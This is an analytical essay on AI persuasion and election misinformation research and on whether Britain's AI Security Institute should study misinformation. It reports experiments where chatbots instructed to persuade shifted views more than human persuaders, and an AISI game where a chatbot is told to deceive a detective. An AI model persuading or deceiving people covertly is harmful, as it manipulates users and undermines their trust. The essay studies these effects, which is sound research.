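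The paper reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of them, participants rated one of ten British policy stances, then chatted in writing with either an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral subject. The team instructed the models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rely on information. Most of the human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000.

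| Human persuaders | Number | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The last column slightly understates what coaching did. The 4.1 figure comes from a separate estimate, and on the same basis the AI led the debaters by 6.0 before coaching. In coaching, the debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be chance.

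The models normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the 13 groups and conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

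This suggests that the number of claims matters more than their truth, although the evidence is a correlation among 13 averages. The people being persuaded didn't do much checking. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation (a correlation of 0.05) to how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The experiment compared the AI with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p, though these were small donations.

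The effects then faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the team resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which the team could not distinguish from zero. The team also detected no lasting effect on donations. It had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o kept 36% to 42% of its effect after one month, so most of the fading seems to happen over weeks and months.

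The paper lists several limits. Participants chose to take part and were paid, and their conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The people in the study were all strangers to one another, and a friend or doctor might do better than a canvasser. The team disabled copying and pasting, which kept AI text out of the humans' replies but also stopped them from using prepared answers. Speech and face-to-face conversation might give different results.

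AI's effects on what people think can also be unrelated to its effects on what they do. In experiments described in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a chatbot tried to get people to sign real British petitions without revealing its aim. According to the later paper's summary, AI can move people to sign and to donate, but information-dense conversations, the best method for changing views, were less effective at producing political action.

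### When voters look for information

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics want information, and nobody has instructed the chatbot to persuade them. Luettgau and colleagues studied this kind of use around the British general election of 4 July 2024.

In the four days after polling day, researchers surveyed 2,499 adults who had been eligible to vote. Only 9% named AI chatbots as a source of political information over the previous four weeks, against 54% for television. In answer to a separate question, 32% of chatbot users said they had asked a chatbot about current affairs or political issues, which is about 13% of everyone surveyed. The researchers describe these people as having sought information relevant to their electoral choice, but the question covered British current affairs in general, so 13% is probably too high an estimate of how many did so.

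The team also ran a randomised trial with 1,147 people. Each participant researched two of four political topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or an internet search engine. Before and after, they used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with true and false statements about all four topics. Research raised belief in the true statements and lowered belief in the false ones, by almost the same amount with either tool. The chatbot users finished slightly faster.

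The trial found no sign that chatbots are worse than search at helping people separate true from false, but it did not rule out a small difference in either direction. In the authors' statistical model, research improved this ability by 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The authors had decided beforehand to treat anything within 0.05 of zero as negligible, and they cite their interval's covering that whole band as further support for no difference. However, the usual test of equivalence requires the interval to sit inside the band, and this one is wider.

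In a second trial, with 1,711 people, the team instructed GPT-4o to be persuasive or to flatter users' existing opinions. Neither version changed beliefs more than the ordinary one did. This does not necessarily contradict the persuasion studies, because the persuasive version argued for a random side, which was the user's own side half the time. Pushes in opposite directions would largely cancel out in the average.

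The models in these trials generally couldn't search the web, as newer ones can, and the team did not test any model known for a strong political slant. Even so, AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concluded that widespread concerns about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated". A government body published this conclusion, although critics of a misinformation remit tend to expect officials to exaggerate the danger.

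### Audits of answers about elections

Audits give a gloomier picture, and their results vary widely. An early one, *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024), reported on tests of five models. According to Quartz's *AI chatbots are nowhere near ready for this year's elections*, the testers included more than 40 state and local election officials. They asked 26 questions and judged 51% of the 130 answers inaccurate. GPT-4, for example, answered that Texas voters could wear a Trump campaign hat to the polls, which the state forbids. Developers have since replaced all five models, so the 51% figure is mainly of historical interest.

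The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, published a more careful audit in September 2026. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models in June 2026 on questions about voting in ten American states. The researchers asked each model 15 ordinary questions per state and five leading ones that contained false or misleading claims, all in both English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers.

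Researchers used official sources to write a full, correct answer to each ordinary question, and seven analysts then sorted the models' answers into categories. The analysts marked an answer as incomplete if its core was right but a voter who followed it could still hit a problem, such as a rejected ballot. They marked other answers as outdated or inaccurate. In English, 29% of answers fell into one of these three categories, but only 12% were outdated or inaccurate. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its answers accurate and complete, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61%.

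Many of the errors came from recent changes in the law. Arizona now gives voters five calendar days after an election to fix a mismatched signature on a postal ballot, but nearly every model gave the old deadline of five business days. The auditors deliberately chose states with recent changes and controversies, so they warn against reading their rates as national averages. In Spanish, 45% of answers were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate, mostly because the models left out conditions and deadlines.

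Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, got much higher numbers. Its *Introducing NewsBench* describes putting 3,136 prompts to four popular chatbots in the months before May 2026 and reports that answers about elections failed 90% of the time. An answer could fail for a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation of a foreign state-controlled outlet. *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, an Anchor Change newsletter by one of Forum AI's own experts, mentions that Claude cited the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when asked what form of government the United States has. That is an odd source, but the answer may well have been correct.

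The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that 36% of chatbots' election answers contained at least one factual error. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, built with advice from experts, and it has a commercial interest in showing that developers need outside evaluators. The figure could still be right, but outsiders would need the graded answers to check it. Anthropic asked to see the underlying data.

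Several groups ran tests specifically for the midterm elections of 3 November 2026.

- Forum AI tested eight models and found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers, as AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reported. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 3 November as the deadline for requesting a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, a week too late. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) points out that AFP reported neither the number of questions nor the scoring method.
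- Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a non-profit that studies democracy, put real voters' questions to seven chatbots in October. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported that 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate. Claude and Microsoft's Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors.
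- States United, a non-profit that works on elections, tested ChatGPT and Google AI. In 2025 it found verifiable factual errors in 8.2% and 6.9% of their answers respectively, and in follow-up tests in three states in 2026 it found none, according to CyberScoop. The answers were still incomplete and inconsistent, as States United's *AI and Elections* says.

| Audit | Tested | What counted as a flaw | Share of answers |
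|---|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues (English) | June 2026 | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 29% |
| Same answers | June 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| Forum AI, elections | By May 2026 | Factual error, partisan lean or poor source | 90% |
| Same answers | By May 2026 | At least one factual error | 36% |
| Forum AI, reported by AFP | Autumn 2026 | At least one factual error | Almost 40% |
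| IFPG, reported by NPR | October 2026 | At least one clear factual error | 5.1% |
| States United, follow-up | 2026 | Verifiable factual error | 0% |

The choice of definition explains much of the spread, but not all of it. Forum AI and IFPG both counted answers with at least one factual error, and one got a figure about seven times the other's. They asked different questions, and IFPG counted only "clear" errors. The length of answers may matter too. Suppose each claim in an answer has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. An answer with n claims then contains at least one error with probability

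1 − 0.98ⁿ

which is 18% for 10 claims and 40% for 25. The model is equally reliable in both cases. An audit that counts flawed answers will therefore make a talkative chatbot look worse than a terse one, and a strict grader who checks every minor detail will find more flaws than a grader who checks only the main point.

How testers access a model also matters. ISD tested five of its six models through an application programming interface (API), the channel that software developers use, and IFPG ran part of its test the same way. The safeguards of the consumer product may not be active in the API. Anthropic objected to IFPG's results for Claude on these grounds, and IFPG replied that it had compared the API with the consumer product and found similar answers. Companies also change their products between tests. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI announced on 20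 October that voting information from the non-profit Democracy Works was live in ChatGPT, four months after ISD had collected its answers.

The audits are more encouraging on conspiracy theories. ISD found that the six models rejected the false or misleading claims in its leading English questions 91% of the time and endorsed them 1% of the time. An AI model did most of the grading, and analysts checked 5% of it. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, found that leading chatbots kept rejecting vote-rigging theories when users insisted on them, according to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*.

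Fact-checkers had covered most of those theories for years, however, so the models had plenty of good material to draw on. Newer falsehoods are harder for them to handle. In late October 2026 a video circulated, probably altered with AI, in which a former student appeared to accuse the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico of sexual misconduct. When NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked chatbots about it, two Google tools and Copilot repeated the claim. AFP asked again after fact-checkers had debunked the video, and the tools then cited the fact-checks.

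### How much it matters in an election

Some researchers think the alarm about AI and elections goes well beyond the evidence. In 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They wrote that producing more falsehoods changes little because people already have access to more than they care to read, and that better-looking fakes would add little because crude ones already satisfy people who want to believe them. They also doubted that personalised messages persuade much better than ordinary ones. In 2025, after a year of elections around the world, Simon and Altay still thought the early claims had been exaggerated.

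The experiments support them on personalisation, which added less than a point. Older research on campaigns also supports them. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 randomised experiments on American political advertisements and found small effects whatever the context, message or audience.

A large effect in an experiment can be small across an electorate. If 5% of voters each had one conversation like those in the 2026 study, and the effect were 1.9 points several months later, average opinion would move by 0.05 × 1.9, or about 0.1 points on a 100-point scale. Both sides would presumably do this, so some of that shift would cancel out. The 5% figure may also be too high, because few people will spend 14 minutes arguing about politics with an AI unless they are paid.

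People who worry about AI persuasion can reasonably reply that a campaign could time its conversations for the last few days before the vote. The same calculation with the immediate effect of 12.9 points gives about 0.6 points, and some elections are decided by less. The sceptics' 2023 argument was also mainly about false content that people generate and post. In the 2025 study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a written message from the same model, so evidence about leaflets and advertisements may not carry over to chatbots. Nobody knows what happens when a person talks to the same chatbot every day for a year. Repeated conversations might sustain an effect that would otherwise fade, or people might get bored.

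AISI wrote in December 2025 that there was little evidence of anyone using these systems to persuade people maliciously at scale, which supports the sceptics. Researchers may have missed some cases, though, because private conversations with chatbots are hard for outsiders to see. The sceptics also seem right that nobody has demonstrated a large effect on an election. Their case is weaker as a forecast, because the models and people's habits are changing quickly.

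### What experiments, field observations and audits leave open

The experiments show that a chatbot instructed to persuade can change the stated views of paid volunteers, and by more than skilled humans can in writing, but that most of the change is gone within months. Pushing a model to be more persuasive also often makes it less accurate. The experiments provide much less evidence about chatbots that nobody has instructed to persuade. The best evidence on those is the British trial, which found no clear difference from internet search.

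Observers in the field have mostly recorded AI use. Survey results differ because the questions differ. In a poll reported by Anchor Change in spring 2026, 9% of American voters said they had ever used AI tools to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter. In an autumn survey by the National Conference on Citizenship, cited by AFP, two in five Americans had used AI tools to search for election information. Both figures miss some people who read an AI summary above their search results without thinking of it as AI.

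There are also signs of deliberate use. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public, which is close to case B. According to NPR, campaigns and influence operations also write web pages for chatbots to pick up and repeat. These reports show that people are trying to influence voters in these ways, but they provide little evidence on whether it works.

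Nobody has measured how often chatbots' wrong answers cause people to lose their vote. An auditor can show that a chatbot gave the wrong deadline in Pennsylvania, but the audits did not follow voters to see who believed the answer, who checked it elsewhere and who missed the deadline. The harm in case A is therefore plausible, but its size is unknown. To measure the effect of persuasion, researchers would need to know how many people have long political conversations with chatbots, which way the chatbots push them, and what those people would otherwise have read or watched. AI companies hold much of the data on the first two questions.

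## The case for including misinformation

People who think AI safety bodies should cover misinformation rarely set out their whole argument in one place. Their argument has five premises when pieced together from what fact-checkers, academics and AISI have published.

1. Advanced AI makes it cheaper to mislead people and makes the attempts more effective.
2. The resulting harm can be severe or can reach very many people.
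3. A government body has access to models and developers that outsiders lack.
4. Nobody else does this testing well.
5. Measuring a harm restricts no one's speech.

If all five hold, AI safety bodies should study misinformation and publish what they find. The argument doesn't require giving officials any say over what AI models may output.

### Whether AI makes deception cheaper and better

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, wrote in its annual report that synthetic media are becoming cheaper, faster and more convincing while the big platforms cut back on moderation. On its *Culture & Society* page, the charity says AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of everything it checks. That share depends on which claims the charity chooses to check, so it doesn't show how much of what people see online is AI-made.

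AI's effect on the cost of persuasion is clearest in conversation. Leaflets have long cost almost nothing to copy, but until recently every persuasive conversation took up someone's working time. Suppose a campaign wants 100,000 conversations of 14 minutes, the typical length in the 2026 study of expert persuaders. Canvassers on £13 an hour would need about 23,000 hours and cost about £300,000. Chatbots would cost £5,000 if the computing for each conversation cost 5p. These prices are invented, but chatbots would be much cheaper at any realistic prices.

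Simon, Altay and Mercier's point about supply also applies to conversations, even cheap ones, because the campaign still has to find 100,000 people willing to talk to it.

Supporters can reply that people increasingly start conversations with chatbots themselves. Full Fact expects chatbots and AI search tools to be routine starting points for political information by the next British general election. A developer that tunes a popular chatbot to persuade, as in case E, already has people's attention. The reply is much weaker when an unknown group launches its own chatbot.

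The premise also needs rewording to cover case A, in which a voter asked a chatbot for a date that she might once have looked up on an official website and got a wrong answer. Nobody made deception cheaper in that case. The premise should be the broader claim that AI changes how people come to be misled, whether through the cost of deception, the skill it requires or people's reliance on a new source.

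### How bad the harm could be

In supporters' most vivid British example, a teenager murdered three girls in Southport in July 2024, and riots followed after false claims about the killer spread online. A report quoted in Hello Rayo's *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit* concluded that AI-generated misinformation "played a role" in spreading divisive falsehoods after the murders. The report described websites that look like news pages, have little or no human oversight and earn money from advertising. People were also spreading rumours without AI, so it is hard to say how much the AI-generated pages added.

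Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study with the University of Westminster, is more systematic. The researchers collected 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered content that people in Britain saw between January 2025 and March 2026, including videos, faked audio, altered images and false statements by chatbots. They judged that 94 left a substantively false or misleading impression and that the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. They then used a harm-risk model from an earlier research project to assess what each item could lead to.

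The results support both sides. The researchers found that 46 items (41%) had a substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific consequences, such as unrest, financial loss or damage to health. The other 66 (59%) had very limited potential or none. The sample was not random, so these percentages can't be generalized to all AI-generated falsehoods. The model also assesses potential rather than actual consequences, so an item that could contribute to a riot may not have contributed to any harm.

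A sceptic could object more strongly to what the researchers counted as a consequence. Of the potential outcomes they identified, 39 could affect a large part of society or all of it, ten a particular group, eight scattered individuals and one a specific person. The society-wide outcomes included unrest, changes in political and social attitudes, and effects on climate policy. Most people would agree that a scam is harmful, but a shift in opinion about climate policy is harmful only if the new opinion is mistaken or people were deceived into it. An official who supports the policy may be too quick to assume so.

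Full Fact's polling has a related weakness because it relies on people to say why their trust has fallen, and people are poor judges of this. In a YouGov survey in March 2026, 80% of British adults said they were concerned about political misinformation. Of those, 48% (about 38% of all adults) said it had damaged their trust in political institutions over the past year, and 27% (about 22% of all adults) said it had affected how likely they were to vote. These are large shares, but some of the concern may come from hearing so often that misinformation is everywhere.

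The best reply is that safety bodies routinely work on potential harms. AISI does not wait for an attack before testing whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, and governments need research to find out whether a suspected harm is large. This is a fair point, but it would justify studying almost any suspected harm, so a body still needs some way of choosing which to study.

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published after the renaming, gives AISI's criteria for choosing risks to work on. One is that a risk could cause "severe and widespread harm" or threaten national security. Supporters' second premise uses the wording "severe or widespread", which is easier to satisfy. For example, thousands of small errors about postal votes would be widespread but probably not severe. Under AISI's wording, misinformation qualifies most easily when it could start riots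 or when a hostile state is behind it.

### What a government body can do that others can't

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can test some models before the public sees them. Its *Research Assistant* advertisement, for a job on the team that studies persuasion, offered "pre-release access to multiple frontier models" and large computing budgets. Its research agenda also mentions privileged access to the tools that developers provide for retraining their models. This access matters because post-training made a large difference to persuasion in AISI's experiments. A tester who can only use the finished product may miss how persuasive a well-funded campaign could make the same model by retraining it.

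Much of the work on misinformation doesn't need the government's special access to models, though. Non-profits ran the election audits on models that were already public, and AISI's largest persuasion study included models that any university could have used. Kyle told the Institute in February 2025 to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Anyone can download an open model, so the government has no special access to those.

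The supporters' better argument is about timing. A developer can fix a problem more easily before release than after millions of people have started using the model. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model unless the company gives them access, and companies have so far been more willing to give access to governments than to other outsiders.

Access to the companies' records of users' conversations would be more valuable still. AISI's criminal misuse team plans to analyse usage data with developers and the police, but AISI's sample objectives include no similar plan for persuasion. Many people who would happily let officials look for fraud would object to officials studying their political conversations, even if anonymised. A state body should therefore be most careful about requesting this data, even though it would do most to settle the second premise.

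The wide disagreement among the election audits gives the fourth premise some support. Few non-profits could afford an experiment with 77,000 participants. Full Fact found that responsibility for elections, online safety and crisis communication in Britain is split among several bodies, with none in charge of the whole.

Full Fact, however, recommends a new statutory Information Resilience Unit to coordinate responses to false information during elections and crises. It does not recommend giving AISI this job. The problem it describes is mostly a lack of coordination, which a laboratory that tests models wouldn't fix. Some outside work is also already good, including the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit of six chatbots.

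This premise also depends partly on the previous one. Outsiders do some of this testing badly because companies won't give them early access or data. If a government persuaded developers to give universities the same access as AISI, the claim that nobody else can do the work would be much weaker. Whether another public body would do it better is a separate question. Full Fact's study with Westminster is labelled "AISI Challenge Fund", which suggests a compromise where the safety body funds the work and independent researchers decide what counts as false.

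### Whether measuring restricts speech

Supporters see a persuasion study as a measurement that doesn't restrict speech. AISI can't order a company to change a model, and publishing a finding leaves everyone free to say what they said before. Full Fact (2024), which describes itself as "robustly pro-free speech", argues that people can challenge misinformation without restricting expression, using content-neutral measures such as transparent labelling. It was writing about responses to misinformation in general, not tests by a government body, so it supports the fifth premise only indirectly.

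The difficulty is that safety bodies don't test models out of curiosity. AISI's agenda says that it shares findings with developers "to drive targeted safety improvements", and its work on crime shows how that happens:

- AISI and its government partners write a set of questions asking for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle money without the auditors noticing.
- They reword or repeat the questions to make a large set and put them to various models.
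- Another AI model grades each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal.
- AISI tells developers where their models are too willing to help, so that the developers can train them to refuse more consistently.

Hardly anyone would object to this for embezzlement. But the same procedure could use questions about immigration or disputed health advice, with answers graded by whether they match the official view. Users might then stop receiving answers that the government had marked as wrong, even though no official had ordered anything and no law had restricted anyone's speech. AISI's agenda contains no such plan, but a measurement can lead to a restriction in a few ordinary steps, even before anyone in government pressures a company.

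Supporters argue that many measurements don't require the tester to decide which claims are true. Researchers can show that a chatbot moves opinions by ten points without judging whether the new opinions are better, so the main result gives the developer no list of forbidden claims. AISI's large persuasion study mostly worked this way. It also graded the accuracy of the chatbots' claims, which did require judgments about truth, but the researchers used the grades to compare models and instructions and did not ask developers to remove particular claims.

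The other reply is that the body can publish its questions, grades and advice to companies, so that critics can see whether it has strayed into politics. This would help a great deal, but AISI doesn't publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because, according to the agenda, its work is too sensitive. Secrecy makes sense for tests involving pathogens but would be much harder to defend for tests involving opinions, so a body that runs both would need separate rules for them.

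The fifth premise is therefore true if it means only that measuring misinformation silences nobody. The conclusion depends on the stronger claim that having a state body cover misinformation won't lead to restrictions later.

### Which premises the conclusion needs

The argument still works with a weaker first premise. Even if AI has not made deception much cheaper, chatbots that give many people wrong answers are something new to study. The second premise is essential, because a government body should not spend public money on a harm that is neither severe nor widespread. The third and fourth premises together show that a government body would add something. If the claim about special access is wrong, supporters could still argue that public money produces larger and more independent studies. They could also argue for tests before release even if others test well.

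The first four premises give reasons to want the research done, while the fifth is a reply to people who accept those reasons but still oppose the remit. Someone can believe that AI deception is dangerous and that AISI is the most capable tester in the world, and still consistently want officials kept away from the subject because they think the danger to lawful speech is worse. More evidence about persuasion won't change that person's mind and may strengthen their opposition, because the more powerfully chatbots shape opinion, the more a government gains by influencing what they say.

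Anyone who accepts the stronger version of the fifth premise can make the case with much weaker support for the other four. If the research can't harm speech, it mainly takes money and staff time, so modest evidence that misinformation causes harm would justify a small programme. The dispute over speech is therefore mainly about the fifth premise, even though most published evidence concerns the first two.

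The five premises leave out money and staff time, which also matter. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report, puts AISI's budget at about eight times the American center's, which would make it roughly $80 million a year. It also reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs in November 2026 that AISI thinks AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. A minister who believes that could accept all five premises and still prefer to spend the next pound on control. Supporters would have to show both that misinformation is a real problem and that it deserves some of the budget.

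### What the critics of the British change actually said

Three organisations that criticised the renaming of AISI in February 2025 did not mention misinformation in their published reactions, so their criticism does not directly support this argument.

Full Fact supports only part of this case, although it is the most tempting of the three to cite because it exists to check facts. Its head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, told UKTN that the change was "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations in AI development". He thought it "simply incorrect" to leave transparency and bias out of the task of making AI safe. He also warned that if the government lost interest in what data companies use to train their models, the most powerful internet platforms would make those decisions. Full Fact's 2026 report does discuss misinformation at length, and it supports the first two premises and part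 of the fourth, but it concludes that there should be a separate unit.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute that works on data and AI, was worried about bias and broader harms to society. In a statement quoted by Say in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, called fast action on criminal misuse "laudable" but was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from AISI's scope. He also mentioned AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and thought that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI.

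Birtwistle said that a narrower approach could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed", and that the government had previously promised to tackle them through AISI. That promise covered misinformation, so a reader could reasonably infer that he would include it, but he did not say so and may have thought bias was the stronger case.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, had a different objection. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, focused on AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. She argued that advanced AI models have security weaknesses of their own, because attackers can exploit them and extract sensitive training data. She welcomed signs that AISI might investigate this, but feared that superficial checks made in the name of security would clear systems for military use too early. She said testing must be "insulated from industry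 partnerships".

Her point about independence is relevant to misinformation, although she didn't apply it there. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reports that the government announced the renaming alongside an agreement to explore using Anthropic's Claude in public services. A government that tests a company's models while negotiating to use them may go easy on the company. The company may also be more eager to please the government, which is what critics of a misinformation remit fear.

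A spokesperson for the technology department told UKTN that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute" and that its mandate was now "crystal clear". The reply did not mention misinformation either.

### Social harms as part of AI safety

Some scholars have long treated false information as an ordinary part of AI safety, which gives supporters an argument that doesn't depend on any politician's list. In 2021, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, sorted 21 risks into six areas. One area, misinformation harms, included false beliefs that people pick up from a model and material harm from bad medical or legal information. The paper put the use of models to make disinformation cheaper under malicious uses. This separates case A from case B, much as the British government did in its 2023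 paper.

Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson made a more political argument in their 2023 *Science* editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?* They said that safety depends on how people and institutions use a system as well as on its technical properties. An accurate model can still do harm if its users trust it too much or its owner uses it to manipulate them. They also argued that technologists alone should not decide which harms count.

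These arguments make it hard to claim that misinformation falls outside the meaning of "AI safety", but they don't show which public body should deal with it. Food safety includes home kitchens, but slaughterhouse inspectors aren't expected to visit them. Lazar and Nelson's argument is also a problem for supporters of including misinformation. If engineers shouldn't decide alone which harms matter, neither should civil servants, so a safety body that chose its own list of harmful falsehoods would be open to the same objection.

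### Removing a subject is political too

Several commentators saw politics in Britain's removal of misinformation from AISI's remit, although opponents of covering the subject sometimes write as though leaving it out were neutral and only adding it were political. Meyer thought AISI's revised mission was part of a strategy of falling into line with Trump's. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, likewise describes Britain as aligning itself with new American priorities.

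The evidence that the United States influenced British ministers is mostly timing. In the same week, Britain and the United States both refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The British government said it refused because the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't address harder questions about national security. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show what ministers would have done under a different American president.

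Ministers make a political choice when they decide which harms the state will investigate, even if they have no hidden motive. They owe the public reasons for dropping a subject as much as for adding one. If governments stop measuring how well chatbots mislead people, the companies that build chatbots and the campaigns that use them will know more about it than the public does.

Opponents can reasonably reply that two choices can be equally political without being equally dangerous. Excluding misinformation may leave people ignorant of a risk, while including it may give a government a way to influence what millions of people read. The first mistake is also easier to correct, since universities and charities can continue the research. Even so, a government that excludes the subject keeps its other means of pressing companies. The argument from politics shows that both choices need defending,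 but it gives no reason to prefer either.

### AISI's Human Influence team

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has kept a team working on subjects close to misinformation throughout. The Human Influence team published its first listed post, on whether AI systems should behave like people, in September 2024. According to AISI's list of posts, the team's articles on chatbots and voters and on persuasion followed in September and December 2025, well after ministers had said that AISI would not focus on freedom of speech. AISI still featured the persuasion study on its homepage in October 2026.

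The research agenda defines the team's subject as the risk of AI "being used to manipulate, persuade, deceive, or imperceptibly influence humans". It identifies three kinds of vulnerability. People may be open to deliberate persuasion, deception or manipulation. They may form one-sided emotional bonds with a chatbot and become easier to manipulate. They may also be influenced without noticing, for commercial or political ends. The job advertisement, which closed in June 2026, adds sycophancy and advice-giving, and says the team develops "mitigation strategies" as well as measuring effects.

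One AISI experiment shows how a government body can study deception without ruling on any public question. In a game, a detective chats with another player to work out their gender, and AISI tells that player either to be honest or to lie. Either role can go to a person or to a chatbot designed to seem as human as possible. Researchers can then see how well the AI reads people's intentions and deceives them, and which groups of people it fools most easily. They know whether a player is lying because they gave the instruction, so they don't need a reference set, and the game doesn't involve anyone's political opinions.

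Other AISI work is closer to misinformation in the ordinary sense. The agenda includes a Societal Resilience programme, new in 2025, that would track large-scale risks as AI spreads. Its examples include the "impact of mass dissemination of AI-generated content" and risks to health or security from unreliable AI outputs. The Full Fact and Westminster study carries a Challenge Fund label and covers content up to March 2026, so AISI appears to have supported research with "misinformation" in its title more than a year after the renaming.

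Supporters can take all this as proof that a state body can study misinformation without a mandate over content. That seems right for the experiments on deception and persuasion, which measure what a conversation does to a person. The large study has also drawn fewer complaints about censorship than the word "misinformation" alone did in Washington. The relative lack of complaint is weak evidence, though, because AISI has mostly published general findings about models and techniques, and nobody knows how critics would react if it graded a named company's answers on immigration.

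The same facts also show that the exclusion is unclear. Meyer concluded from the government's announcement that AISI was "no longer keeping an eye on societal risks", but the agenda includes two programmes devoted to them. The department could answer that neither programme is about bias or freedom of speech, but the mandate was not "crystal clear" if a careful reader of the announcement couldn't tell that this work would continue.

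The vagueness is a problem for both sides. Supporters have a programme that ministers could end without announcing a change of remit, because no minister has publicly said that misinformation belongs in it. AISI says that its list of risks may change and that government priorities inform its future research. Opponents have no written limit to hold AISI to if the team moves from measuring persuasion to grading opinions. The government has not used later opportunities to settle the point. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out Burnham's four proposed guardrails for AI, which cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, and none of them mentions misinformation.

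One item in the agenda suggests a way to handle even case D, the chatbot that disputes official health advice. The Human Influence team plans to study whether people who ask AI models for advice on health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off. By that measure, a chatbot that correctly disagreed with officials would do well, and one that repeated outdated advice might do badly. AISI would be testing the advice by its results, without having to treat the government's current position as correct. Such studies are slow, and for many questions nobody could follow enough people for long enough, so they couldn't replace audits of simple facts like registration deadlines.

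## The risk of government pressure on lawful speech

Most opponents of a misinformation remit know that AISI and CAISI can't order a developer to change a chatbot's answers. They think officials wouldn't need an order, because a company that depends on the government may restrict lawful speech after a hint, or even unprompted.

### How pressure could work without legal powers

Jawboning usually brings to mind an angry call from a minister's office. A body that tests AI models could get the same result politely.

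1. Officials at the body write a list of false claims and put them to every major model. Some of the claims are disputed, like the health advice in case D.
2. They send each developer its score and the answers they marked wrong, with a copy to ministers.
3. One developer has scored badly. It is also bidding for a government contract, waiting for an export licence or hoping that ministers will soften a bill. Nobody at the testing body mentions any of this.
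4. The developer's managers decide that the disputed answers aren't worth a quarrel. Engineers train the model to repeat the official position or to decline the question.
5. People who ask about the subject now get a blander answer, or a different one. They don't know that the answer has changed, and no order exists that anyone could challenge in court.

The managers may find it sensible to give way even if they think a reprisal is very unlikely. Let L be what the developer would lose if the government turned against it, and let p be how much a refusal to change the answers raises the chance of that. Let c be the cost of the change, including any customers it drives away. A developer that cares only about money will give way if

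p × L > c

Suppose the developer could lose £200 million in contracts, and refusing to change the answers raises the chance of that by one percentage point. The expected loss from refusing is £2 million. If changing the answers costs £100,000, the developer will change them, even though its managers think there is a 99% chance that refusing would make no difference. These figures are invented, but they show that fear of losing contracts can lead a developer to change answers even if no one has threatened it.

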